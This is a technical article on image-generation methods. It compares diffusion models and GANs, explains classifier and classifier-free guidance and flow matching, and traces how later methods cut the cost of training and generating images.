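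"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" first tested changes to the U-Net one at a time, on ImageNet at 128 pixels. Together, the useful changes lowered the FID from 13.21 to 10.21 after 1.2 million training steps. Shrinking and enlarging the picture with a building block from BigGAN helped most, lowering the FID by 1.21 on its own. Splitting attention into four parallel parts lowered it by 0.82, and using attention at more levels of the U-Net by 0.66. In a separate test, changing how the network received the category and noise level made a difference of about 2 points.

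At 256 pixels the improved model, ADM, still scored worse than BigGAN-deep, with an FID of 10.94. Guidance lowered ADM's FID to 4.59. The table compares training compute in V100-days, where one V100-day is the work one V100 chip does in 24 hours. Recall measures variety as the share of real pictures that closely resemble a generated one.

| Model, ImageNet 256×256 | V100-days | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
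| BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 0.28 |
| ADM with guidance, full training | 962 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| ADM with guidance, stopped early | 393 | 6.49 | 0.50 |
| ADM with guidance, two stages | 126 | 4.93 | 0.52 |

Reaching the FID score of 4.59 took roughly four to eight times as much compute as BigGAN-deep. The two-stage version is a fairer comparison because it needed no more compute than BigGAN-deep, and its FID was still 29% lower. In that version, one diffusion model generated an image 64 pixels wide and another enlarged it to 256, so most of the computation was on small images. Later in 2021, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* reported results close to ADM's with much less compute.

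ADM needed 250 steps for each picture, against a GAN's single pass, although a faster procedure with 25 steps still scored 5.44.

### Guidance with a classifier

Guidance follows from Bayes' rule. For a picture $x$ and a category $y$, such as "corgi", the rule is

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to $x$ then gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that the probability rises fastest. As $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the picture, it drops out:

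$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term on the right points towards realistic pictures of any kind. A diffusion model already provides this term, since it is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The second term points towards pictures that look more like corgis, and an image classifier can provide it. Adding the two at every step can make a diffusion model draw a chosen category even if it was trained without category labels.

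The improvement in quality comes from multiplying the second term by a number $\gamma$ greater than 1. In the plain-language derivation by Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, this changes the target of the process to

$$p_\gamma(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^\gamma$$

Suppose two pictures are equally likely overall, and the classifier gives a typical corgi a probability of 0.9 and an odd-looking one 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the typical corgi is 1.5 times as likely to appear, so when one of the two appears, it is the typical one 60% of the time. With $\gamma = 4$, it is $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ times as likely, and the share rises to about 84%. With $\gamma = 10$, the share is 98%. As $\gamma$ rises, the pictures look more clearly like corgis, but unusual ones become rare.

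Dhariwal and Nichol needed this amplification when they guided a model trained without category labels. At a strength of 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the right category, but they did not look like that category to a person. Raising the strength to 10 fixed this and lowered the FID from 33.0 to 12.0.

They got their best results by adding guidance to a model that already took the category as input. In the table below, precision measures fidelity as the share of generated pictures that closely resemble real ones.

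| Classifier strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Even at the strength with the best FID, the model kept far more variety than BigGAN-deep, whose recall was 0.28.

### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance requires a specially trained classifier, because ordinary ones aren't trained on very noisy pictures. Following the classifier's gradient can also change the pixels in ways that raise its confidence without making the picture look right. FID and the Inception Score both rely on an image classifier too, so some researchers wondered whether guidance was improving the pictures or just raising their scores.

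Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. During training, their program hides the category from the network at random, for example 10% of the time. The same network therefore learns to predict noise both with and without a category. Bayes' rule, used in the other direction, says that $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$. The difference between the two predictions can therefore take the place of the classifier's gradient:

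$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The guidance strength is $w$, which equals $\gamma - 1$ in the earlier notation. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.6 for a pixel when given the category and 0.5 without it. With $w = 3$, the program uses $4 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The category raises the prediction by 0.1, and guidance makes that increase four times as large. With text prompts, the caption replaces the category.

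The effect of different strengths on ImageNet at 128 pixels, with 256 steps per picture, was as follows.

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance cut the FID by two-thirds. Stronger guidance kept raising the Inception Score, but it also reduced variety, which made the FID worse, and tended to oversaturate the colours. At $w = 4$ the model still beat BigGAN-deep at its most truncated setting on both measures. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety can do harm when some groups or subjects are rare in the data.

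"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" also partly addresses the suspicion that guidance improves image-quality scores only by exploiting the classifiers used to compute them. Its method never uses a classifier's gradient, so its better scores can't come from exploiting a classifier through that gradient.

Classifier-free guidance makes training almost no harder, but each step of generating an image needs two passes through the network. With the same number of passes, its best FID was slightly worse than that of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model (3.02 against 2.97). Its main advantage is that it works with any kind of input, including sentences. OpenAI's GLIDE soon used it to generate images from text.

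Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that guidance was probably the main reason for the spectacular results of the previous six months, which included DALL-E 2 and Imagen. He had not measured this, but the ImageNet figures fit his view. Guidance lowered ADM's FID by 58%, while the changes to the U-Net had lowered it by 23% in smaller tests. Making a diffusion model favour its most probable pictures is no substitute for guidance, because the pictures come out blurry.

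Parti, an autoregressive model, also used classifier-free guidance, so the technique is not unique to diffusion. Dieleman suspected that it worked better in diffusion models because they adjust the whole picture at once, while an autoregressive model adjusts one piece at a time. After a reader pointed out that diffusion guidance acts on noisy pictures rather than the finished one, Dieleman accepted that only experiments could show whether the difference mattered.

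### Flow matching

Newer models often use a simpler objective, flow matching, which Lipman and colleagues described in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). It replaces the schedule of noise levels with a straight line between the picture and the noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, which is the direction and speed of travel along the line:

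$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2\right]$$

For the pixel from the earlier example, with a value of 0.5 and noise of 1, the velocity is 0.5. Halfway along the line, its value is 0.75. To generate a picture, the program starts at the noise end and moves back in small steps, each time subtracting the predicted velocity times the step length. From 0.75, moving back half a unit of time returns the pixel to $0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

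A single step from noise to picture would still fail, because many lines between pictures and noise pass through the same point and the network learns their average direction. The path from noise to picture is therefore usually curved, but it is often straighter than in earlier diffusion models, so fewer steps may be enough.

With the usual Gaussian noise, flow matching is mathematically a form of diffusion with a different noise schedule and different loss weights, so its benefit is modest. SiT, which Dufour and colleagues later used to study chance variation in FID scores, has the same network as the diffusion transformer DiT and uses the same computation per pass. Switching to a flow-matching objective and a different sampling method lowered the best FID on ImageNet from 2.27 to 2.06. This 9% gain is larger than chance would normally explain, but much smaller than the gain from guidance.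 Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use flow matching.

### Did GANs fail?

In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, the essayist Gwern disputes both usual explanations for the switch, that diffusion scales better and that GANs are too unstable for large, varied collections. When Gwern wrote the essay, the only scaling study of diffusion was modest and covered an outdated model, and there were none of GANs. That was too little evidence to tell which family improved faster with compute.

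As evidence on GAN stability, Gwern cites BigGAN's training on JFT-300M, where the collapses seen on ImageNet did not occur. Brock told Gwern that BigGAN had not run into trouble afterwards, and that his interests had moved to other kinds of network. Gwern also belonged to Tensorfork, a volunteer group that in 2020 trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on about 110 million images from several very different collections. Gwern reports that neither model became unstable. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none.

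Gwern concludes that GANs fell out of favor mostly through historical accident, because the people who knew how to scale them stopped working on them and those who later had the money for large models preferred other methods.

This is a good case that GANs can train on large collections, but it doesn't show that they would have produced equally good pictures. Tensorfork's StyleGAN2 produced mostly suggestive blobs. The group's BigGAN pictures were also poor, partly because of a bug and partly because the group stopped long before training was complete. On JFT-300M, even the best BigGAN had an FID of 13.75, while real photographs scored 1.94. Brock and colleagues said only that larger datasets might partly relieve the instability. The lack of reported failures is also weak evidence, since researchers seldom publish training runs that didn't work.

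Later GANs support part of Gwern's argument. StyleGAN-XL, from early 2022, scored an FID of 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, practically the same as DiT's 2.27 at the end of that year. Its discriminator used features from networks already trained to classify ImageNet, which may have improved its FID more than the quality of its images.

GigaGAN was a more direct test because it generated images from text. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), Kang, Zhu and colleagues found that simply enlarging StyleGAN2 made training unstable, even with billions of web images. After redesigning the generator and discriminator, they successfully trained a GAN with a billion parameters. It produced a 512-by-512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds. Its FID on COCO was 9.09, better than the 9.62 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the researchers acknowledged that its images did not yet look as good as DALL-E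 2's.

In *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues introduced R3GAN, which addressed the instability by changing the training objective. Its discriminator compares each generated picture with a real one, which reduces the generator's reward for drawing the same picture repeatedly. They also penalized sharp changes in the discriminator's output for both real and generated pictures, and proved that training settles down once it is close enough to the solution. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in a single pass, while Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model had scored 2.07 with 250 steps. Commercial products need much larger pictures than these.

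Hyun, Lee and Heo then built both networks of a GAN from transformers in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025). Larger versions were unstable until the researchers adjusted the learning rate to the network's width, much as developers of diffusion transformers do. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.96 on ImageNet at 256 pixels after 40 passes through the data. DiT reached a better score, 2.27, but took about 1,400 passes. Passes don't measure compute, because a GAN trains two networks, but a gap that large suggests that GANs can learn quickly.

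Autoregressive models have made a stronger comeback, which shows that good pictures don't depend on diffusion. Parti matched Imagen's FID in 2022, VAR overtook DiT on ImageNet in 2024, and OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in 2025.

Even Stable Diffusion used some GAN training. Its compressor turns pictures into latents and back, and the developers trained this compressor partly against a discriminator because that made the decoded pictures sharper.

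### What a comparison at equal compute can show

Dhariwal and Nichol's two-stage model is good evidence that diffusion did not need more compute to first beat BigGAN. The scaling formula of Liang and colleagues implies that the same 29% reduction in FID, without the change of method, would take about four times as much compute. This estimate is very rough, because the formula describes text-to-image models and a CLIP-based version of FID.

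The 29% also reflects more than the change of objective. The diffusion model had better attention, a separate upscaling stage and the benefit of two and a half years of other research. A GAN could have used some of these too. Without guidance, the single-stage diffusion model would have lost to the GAN despite using far more compute, so a comparison in early 2021 would have favoured GANs.

V100-days are an imperfect measure too. Dhariwal and Nichol estimated BigGAN-deep's total from rough figures for Google's chips, so it covers a twofold range. They also sped up their own code, from 4.4 to 6.4 images per second on each chip at 256 pixels. With the slower code, training the generator of the single-stage model would have taken about 1,330 V100-days instead of 916, for the same method and the same pictures.

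For text-to-image models, the closest comparison favors the GAN. GigaGAN took 4,783 days of training on an A100 chip, about three-quarters of the 6,250 for Stable Diffusion, and had a slightly lower (better) FID. However, the two projects used different data and networks, and FID poorly predicts which pictures people prefer.

Both comparisons cover only one compute budget per model, so they can't show which family gains more as compute grows. Testing that would require training models of several sizes from each family on the same data, with equally careful tuning. Abra and the other scaling studies did this only for diffusion.

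Published compute figures for a finished model also leave out failed runs and the time researchers spend on tuning. A GAN that matches diffusion after months of tuning is a worse choice for a company than a diffusion model that works at the first attempt. This difference may be the best reason for the switch, but the compute figures can't confirm it.

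## How much did later methods cut the cost of training and generation?

In 2024, researchers at Sony AI and the University of California, Riverside, trained an image model that roughly matches Stable Diffusion 1.5 on standard tests, using 1/118 of the chip time. Diffusion models that took 250 passes through the network to generate a picture in 2021 can now work with one to eight, though they get worse at rendering long text. But the cheapest training runs only reach the quality of 2022 models, and they all use components that other organisations paid to train.

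### Latent diffusion

Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, made the first big cut in computation. Stable Diffusion's compressor divides a picture's width and height by 8 and stores four numbers at each remaining position. A 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel therefore shrinks from 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, the 48-fold reduction mentioned earlier.

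Developers train the compressor once to shrink and rebuild pictures, and can then reuse it for many diffusion models. It must compress pictures enough that the diffusion network doesn't use most of its computation on fine texture, but not so much that it discards detail the decoder can't rebuild.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* compares six factors for dividing an image's width and height, from 1 (no compression) to 32. Each model had the same number of parameters, trained for the same number of steps and ran on a single A100 chip. Models with factors of 1 and 2 learned slowly, and those with a factor of 32 soon stopped improving. Factors of 4 and 8 worked best overall. After 2 million steps on ImageNet, the FID with a factor of 8 was 38 points lower than without compression.

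That gap reflects how fast the models improved during training more than how good they could become. ADM, which worked directly on pixels and used much more compute, reached an FID of 10.94 without guidance, close to latent diffusion's 10.56.

A 48-fold reduction in numbers makes training less than 48 times faster. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, compressing the images by a factor of 4 along each side left a sixteenth as many positions, but training ran only about 2.9 times as fast and generation 3.7 times as fast. After six passes through the data, the model that used compressed images had an FID of 15.2, against 24.7 for the pixel model.

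Latents also speed up learning in much larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Z-Image on more than 20 billion image-caption pairs. One worked on latents and the other on pixels, with everything else the same. The pixel version took much longer to learn basic shapes and layouts, and it had not caught up when the compute ran out.

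Jiang and colleagues suspect that latents help because they already describe a picture in a compact, organised form, so the diffusion network has less to learn. This is plausible because a transformer's computation depends on its number of patches, and a pixel model with patches 16 pixels wide has as many as Z-Image, a latent model. In a transformer, latents may therefore reduce what the network has to learn more than they reduce its computation.

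### Training on part of each picture

Another way to save computation is to give a transformer fewer patches per picture. In the Sony AI project *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) randomly dropped 75% of the patches during training.

Deleting that many patches works badly on its own, because the network gets no information about most of the picture. The team therefore put a small transformer, the patch-mixer, in front of the main one. It has about 13% as many parameters and processes every patch before any are deleted, so each remaining patch carries some information about the deleted ones. The main network then learns to remove noise from the remaining patches only. A short final phase trains it on complete pictures.

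Dropping three-quarters of the patches saves less than three-quarters of the computation, partly because the patch-mixer still processes every patch. The team's compute totals imply that one training step at 256 by 256 pixels took about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP with masking and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ without it, a saving of 61%.

A developer could get most of masking's saving by training a smaller network on whole pictures instead. When Sehwag and colleagues gave both approaches the same compute in a small experiment, masking 75% of patches gave an FID of 6.96 and the smaller network 7.09. That gap is below the 2% that Dufour and colleagues recommend treating as inconclusive. A version of FID that uses CLIP's features showed a clearer advantage for masking, at 4.17 against 4.56. But at 87.5% masking, the smaller network had the better FID (7.52 against 8.35), so masking is useful only up to a point.

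Token routing makes some patch tokens skip layers instead of deleting them. In TREAD, a method from 2025, a random half of the tokens skip the middle layers and rejoin the others near the end. SPRINT, from the same year, sends only a quarter of the tokens through the middle layers but runs the first and last layers on all of them.

### Learning from an existing vision model

A diffusion network has to learn what pictures contain as well as how to remove noise. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) introduced REPA, a method that makes the first task easier by training the network to match DINOv2, a vision model that Meta had already trained.

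During training, DINOv2 receives the clean picture and produces features, a list of numbers for each patch. The diffusion network receives a noisy version of the same picture. A small extra network translates its internal numbers, taken after the eighth of its 28 blocks, into the format of DINOv2's features. The loss then includes a reward for similarity:

$$L = L_{\text{velocity}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{sim}(y_n, h_n)$$

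$L_{\text{velocity}}$ is the flow-matching loss from the previous section. $y_n$ stands for DINOv2's features for patch $n$, $h_n$ for the translated numbers, and $N$ for the number of patches. The similarity is usually a cosine, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the average similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls by 0.2. DINOv2 stays fixed throughout training and isn't needed afterward.

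On ImageNet, SiT-XL normally takes 7 million steps to reach an FID of 8.3 without guidance. With REPA, it reaches 7.9 in 400,000 steps, or 17.5 times fewer. Final quality improved less, with the best FID under ordinary guidance falling from 2.06 to 1.80. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) lowers the FID at 400,000 steps further, to 7.17, by also matching structure across patches.

REPA's 17.5-fold gain depends on DINOv2, which Meta had already trained. The figure counts only the generator's training steps, so it leaves out the compute Meta used to train DINOv2 and the extra compute needed to run it on each training picture.

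### SR-DiT, one addition at a time

In *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion*, Bhanded (2025) combined many of these methods in a small model called SR-DiT. Each model in the table was trained for 400,000 steps on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and the scores were measured without guidance.

| Addition | What it does | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (SiT-B) | – | 33.0 |
| REPA | matches DINOv2's features | 24.4 |
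| REG | extends REPA by also generating DINOv2's summary of the whole picture | 15.2 |
| INVAE | uses a compressor whose latents are easier to learn | 10.56 |
| SPRINT | sends a quarter of the tokens through the middle layers | 4.58 |
| RMSNorm | rescales numbers between layers more simply | 4.56 |
| RoPE | encodes each patch's position as a rotation | 4.09 |
| QK Norm | rescales the numbers that attention compares | 4.02 |
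| Value residual | reuses some of the first layer's output in later layers | 3.64 |
| Contrastive flow matching | penalises predictions that would also fit other pictures | 3.61 |
| Time shifting | trains more on noisier pictures | 3.56 |
| Balanced sampling | tests equal numbers of pictures from each category | 3.49 |

The final model has 140 million parameters, up from 130 million at the start, and needed 80 hours of H200 chip time, which would cost $160 at $2 an hour. Its FID is far better than the 8.3 of SiT-XL, which has 685 million parameters and trained for 7 million steps.

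REPA, REG, INVAE and SPRINT account for 96% of the fall in FID, although each method's share might have been different if they had been added in another order. Among the later additions, only RoPE and value residual lowered the FID by clearly more than 2%, so the small gains from the others could be due to a lucky random seed. Balanced sampling only changes which pictures go into the test, so it doesn't improve the model.

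Bhanded also reports KDD, a distance based on DINOv2's features, and considers it closer to human judgement than FID. The model's best KDD (lower is better) was 0.319, just before time shifting raised it to 0.336. DINOv2 was also the model's teacher, so KDD may be biased towards models like this one.

### Testing the same methods on text prompts

SR-DiT can only generate pictures of ImageNet's categories. Photoroom, a photo-editing company, tested many of the same methods on PRX, a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the results. Each run below lasted 100,000 steps and used a dataset of a million pictures made with Midjourney, with 256 pictures per step at 256 by 256 pixels.

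| Change to the baseline | FID | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.20 | 3.95 |
| REPA with DINOv2 | 16.60 | 3.66 |
| REPA with DINOv3, a newer version | 14.64 | 3.46 |
| REPA and a compressor designed for it | 12.08 | 3.39 |
| FLUX.2's compressor | 12.07 | 1.79 |
| Muon | 15.55 | – |
| Contrastive flow matching | 20.03 | 3.75 |
| TREAD | 21.61 | 4.11 |
| SPRINT | 22.56 | 4.20 |
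| Parameters stored in 16 bits | 21.87 | – |

Better latents helped most, but FLUX.2's compressor more than halved the training speed because it is a larger network and stores more numbers at each position. Muon, an optimiser (the rule that uses the loss to adjust the parameters), lowered the FID by 15% without changing the network.

In the last row, the team had accidentally stored the parameters in 16 bits instead of keeping a 32-bit master copy. The mistake raised the FID by 20%, about as much as the better REPA version lowered it. An unrelated coding error can therefore make a method look good or bad.

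REPA helped, but the team found that it helped less than on ImageNet. In a longer run, textures and fine detail improved noticeably when the team switched REPA off after about 200,000 steps. DINOv2's features leave out much fine detail, so matching them for too long probably limits the generator.

Routing made these models only 4–6% faster and clearly worse, although SPRINT had more than halved SR-DiT's FID. Resolution is one likely reason. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where pictures have many more tokens, TREAD sped up training by 23% and lowered the FID from 17.42 to 14.10. SPRINT sped it up by 42% and lowered the FID slightly, to 16.90. Guidance may be another reason, since ordinary guidance works less well on routed models and Bhanded didn't use it.

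The team also replaced the Midjourney pictures with a million real photographs. FID improved to 16.6, but scores based on CLIP and DINOv2 got worse. The model trained on photographs produced more natural textures, while the one trained on synthetic pictures produced more coherent objects and layouts.

### From $600,000 to about $1,500

A small company or even an individual can now afford to train a text-to-image model because of these methods, better software and cheaper chips. The fifth column prices all chip time at $1.50 per A100-hour to remove differences in rental price. An hour on an H100 counts as 2.5 A100-hours, the ratio Sehwag and colleagues measured, and the same ratio is assumed for an H200.

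| Year | Model | Chip-hours | Stated cost | Cost at $1.50 per A100-hour | COCO FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1 | 150,000 (A100) | $600,000 | $225,000 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion 2 replication | 21,000 (A100) | under $42,000 | $31,500 | – | – |
| 2023 | PixArt-α | 18,000 (A100) | $28,400 | $27,000 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| 2024 | MicroDiT | 500 (H100) | $1,890 | $1,900 | 12.66 | 0.46 |
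| 2026 | PRX, 24-hour run | 768 (H200) | about $1,500 | $2,900 | – | – |

The scores come from Sehwag and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion 1.5. The GigaGAN paper reports an FID of 9.62 for the same version, so a difference of one or two points in that column means little.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, valuing the chip time at market price, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. He guessed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100-hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion.

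The replication of Stable Diffusion 2 shows how much software alone can save. Patel, Yuen and colleagues, in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, describe how the company MosaicML made its code faster and so trained the model for $47,700. The network and the training method stayed practically the same, but the program did less unnecessary work:

- It computed the latents and encoded captions once and stored them, because the compressor and text encoder never change during training.
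- It did some operations in 16 bits that developers usually run in 32, which freed memory for larger batches.
- It divided each parameter update among the chips, so that they no longer all repeated the same work.
- It kept a running average of the parameters, which many developers use as the final model, only for the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps.

Together with a fix to the attention software, these changes made training 2.71 times as fast. *CommonCanvas* (2024) estimates that training costs $90,000 to $140,000 without such optimisations and about $38,000 to $42,000 with them, and reports that its model performs practically the same as Stable Diffusion 2. The lower estimate leaves out testing the model and restarting after hardware failures, so the actual run cost somewhat more.

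PixArt-α combined a diffusion transformer with detailed machine-written captions and trained in three stages, learning first pixel patterns, then how to match images to text, then visual appeal. In *PixArt-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) put the cost of its 675 A100-days of training at $26,000, slightly below the figure Sehwag's team gives. Its COCO FID of 7.32 is close to Parti's 7.23, but its chip time, assuming 30% utilisation, implies only about a hundredth of Parti's compute.

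PixArt-α, however, started from a DiT already trained for 7 million steps on ImageNet. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that the model tends to draw distorted pictures without that start. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier training took 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of PixArt-α's own total, so including it would add little. The 2024 paper also reports that PixArt-α's network did worse than Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net after the same number of training steps. The savings therefore probably came more from the data and the starting parameters than from the transformer.

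### Why 118-fold is not 317-fold

MicroDiT, the Sony AI model, cost $1,890. Dividing Stable Diffusion's $600,000 by that gives 317, yet Sehwag and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 118. Their figure compares chip time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have needed 781.2 days on a machine with eight A100s, and MicroDiT would have needed 6.6:

$$\frac{781.2}{6.6} \approx 118$$

The rest comes from a difference in rental price. Mostaque's $600,000 works out at $4 per A100-hour, while Sehwag and colleagues assumed $1.50. At $1.50, Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours would cost $225,000, which is 119 times $1,890. The factor of 317 therefore combines a 118-fold cut in chip time with a 2.7-fold difference in the assumed rental price.

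Chen and colleagues put the cost of the same Stable Diffusion run at $320,000. Comparing dollar figures from different papers can easily suggest a twofold improvement that didn't happen or hide one that did, so it is safer to compare chip-hours or FLOP.

MicroDiT needed 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. Besides using masking, the team replaced one part of every other block with eight smaller networks, or experts, each of which processes only some of the patches. This improved the COCO FID from 13.7 to 12.7 with little extra computation. They also tried the kind of compressor used in many recent models, which stores 16 numbers at each position instead of four. It reproduces pictures more accurately and can help when the training budget is large, but on this small budget it lowered the GenEval score from 0.46 to 0.40.

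### One day of training

The PRX run combined the methods that had done best in Photoroom's earlier tests. According to Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (2026), the team trained the model for 24 hours on 32 H200 chips at about $2 an hour each, or about $1,500 in total. That is less than MicroDiT cost, but the run used about 50% more chip-hours on chips at least as fast.

Photoroom left out the compressor and trained directly on pixels, in patches 32 pixels wide. The network predicted the clean picture instead of noise or velocity. Clean pictures are easier to predict because, unlike noise, they have regular structure. Two more loss terms used features from other vision networks to compare the prediction with the real picture. The team also used TREAD, REPA with DINOv3, and Muon. The run took 100,000 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, then 20,000 at 1,024 by 1,024 without REPA.

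Photoroom's run shows only that pixel training can work on a small budget. Photoroom didn't train a latent version with the same recipe, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that latents speed up learning in Z-Image.

The model followed prompts well and had a consistent style. It also produced glitches in textures, occasional odd anatomy and unreliable results on very hard prompts. The team blames these flaws on too little training and too little variety in the data. The team published sample pictures and progress curves, but no final scores that allow a direct comparison with MicroDiT.

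### Generating a picture in fewer steps

Faster samplers skip most of a diffusion model's noise levels without retraining the network. DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in 2020, uses the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ to estimate the clean picture, and then mixes that estimate with the same noise at a much lower level $s$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \qquad x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\epsilon$$

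The pixel from the previous section had a true value of 0.5. At level 500 its noisy value was 1.10, and the network predicted noise of 0.9. The first formula gives an estimate of $(1.10 - 0.96 \times 0.9)/0.28 \approx 0.84$. The second formula then takes the pixel straight to level 250, replacing 250 small steps with one pass. The picture's weight at that level is 0.72 and the noise's is 0.69, so the pixel's new value is $0.72 \times 0.84 + 0.69 \times 0.9 \approx 1.23$.

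The estimate of 0.84 is far from the true value because an error of 0.1 in the noise became an error of 0.34 in the picture. The network can correct such errors at lower noise levels, so a sampler still needs several steps. Cutting ADM's steps from 250 to 25 raised its FID by 19%. Later models needed fewer steps. Sehwag and colleagues list 250 for GLIDE in 2021, 50 for Stable Diffusion in 2022 and 20 for PixArt-α in 2023.

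Generating a picture in fewer than about ten steps usually requires distillation. The developer trains a new network, the student, to produce in a few steps what the original model, the teacher, produces in many. In a common version called distribution matching, the student generates a picture and the program adds noise to it. The teacher and a second diffusion network, which trains continually on the student's pictures, each predict how to remove the noise. The difference between their predictions shows how to change the student's pictures to make them more like the teacher's.

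Distilling an existing model takes little compute compared with training the original. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024) describes turning PixArt-α into a one-step generator in about two days on four A100s, then using as much compute again to train it to match human preferences. The two stages total 16 A100-days, about 2% of what it took to train PixArt-α.

Jiang and colleagues measured the loss in quality for two current models. They generated each 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture on a single H800 chip. The DPG benchmark tests long, detailed prompts, OneIG tests a range of abilities, and LongText tests how well models render long text in images.

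| Model | Passes | Seconds | GenEval | DPG | OneIG | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 100 | 20.12 | 0.75 | 86.9 | 0.566 | 0.933 |
| Z-Image-Turbo (distilled) | 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 85.3 | 0.520 | 0.864 |
| FLUX.2 klein Base | 100 | 20.25 | 0.80 | 84.9 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| FLUX.2 klein (distilled) | 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 84.4 | 0.537 | 0.476 |

The 100 passes are probably 50 steps, since guidance needs two passes per step. Distillation made both models more than 20 times as fast. GenEval scores rose slightly and DPG scores fell by less than 2%. Lettering declined most, with LongText scores falling by 7% for Z-Image and 13% for FLUX.2 klein. Overall GenEval scores also failed to reflect the losses from distillation in an older pair of models. Sehwag and colleagues list Stability AI's SDXL and its distilled version, SDXL-Turbo, at 0.55 each, although SDXL-Turbo did better at counting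 and worse at colours and positions.

With only four passes, the decoder takes up a noticeable share of the generation time. Jiang and colleagues therefore converted the trained latent model into one that outputs pixels directly. They started from its parameters and continued training on a mixture of real pictures and the old model's output. They used both because the model learned the new format too slowly from real pictures alone, and training only on generated pictures passed on faults such as malformed letters.

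Removing the decoder made the 100-pass model only 1.1 times as fast. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels helped more, cutting the tokens from 4,096 to 1,024 and the generation time to 4.56 seconds. Training with 32-pixel patches from the start of the conversion produced local flaws, so the team used 16-pixel patches first. After distillation to four passes, the model generated a picture in 0.20 seconds, about a hundredth of the time the original Z-Image took. It scored 0.873 on LongText, slightly better than Z-Image-Turbo but below the original's 0.933.

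GANs have thus lost most of their speed advantage. GigaGAN took 0.13 seconds to generate an image with a quarter as many pixels, although it ran on an older chip.

### How the cheap models compare with the leaders

MicroDiT's GenEval score of 0.46 is slightly above Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.43 and far below the 0.84 of GPT Image 1 and the 0.87 of Qwen-Image. It put objects in the requested position in 9% of attempts, compared with about 75% for GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image. It also failed to write even simple words, although its training data included pictures with text.

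COCO FID does not show this gap. PixArt-α nearly matches Parti on FID, but it scores 0.48 on GenEval, below DALL-E 2's 0.52. A cheap model can therefore reproduce the general look of photographs long before it can count or arrange objects correctly.

These costs also exclude much of the work that the models relied on. MicroDiT used a text encoder and compressor from other developers, and 15 million of its 37 million training pictures came from other image generators. Its $1,890 cost excludes the computation used to encode the pictures and captions. PRX trained entirely on synthetic pictures and learned from DINOv3. Its $1,500 cost excludes more than a dozen earlier test runs, which lasted about seven hours each at the baseline's speed.

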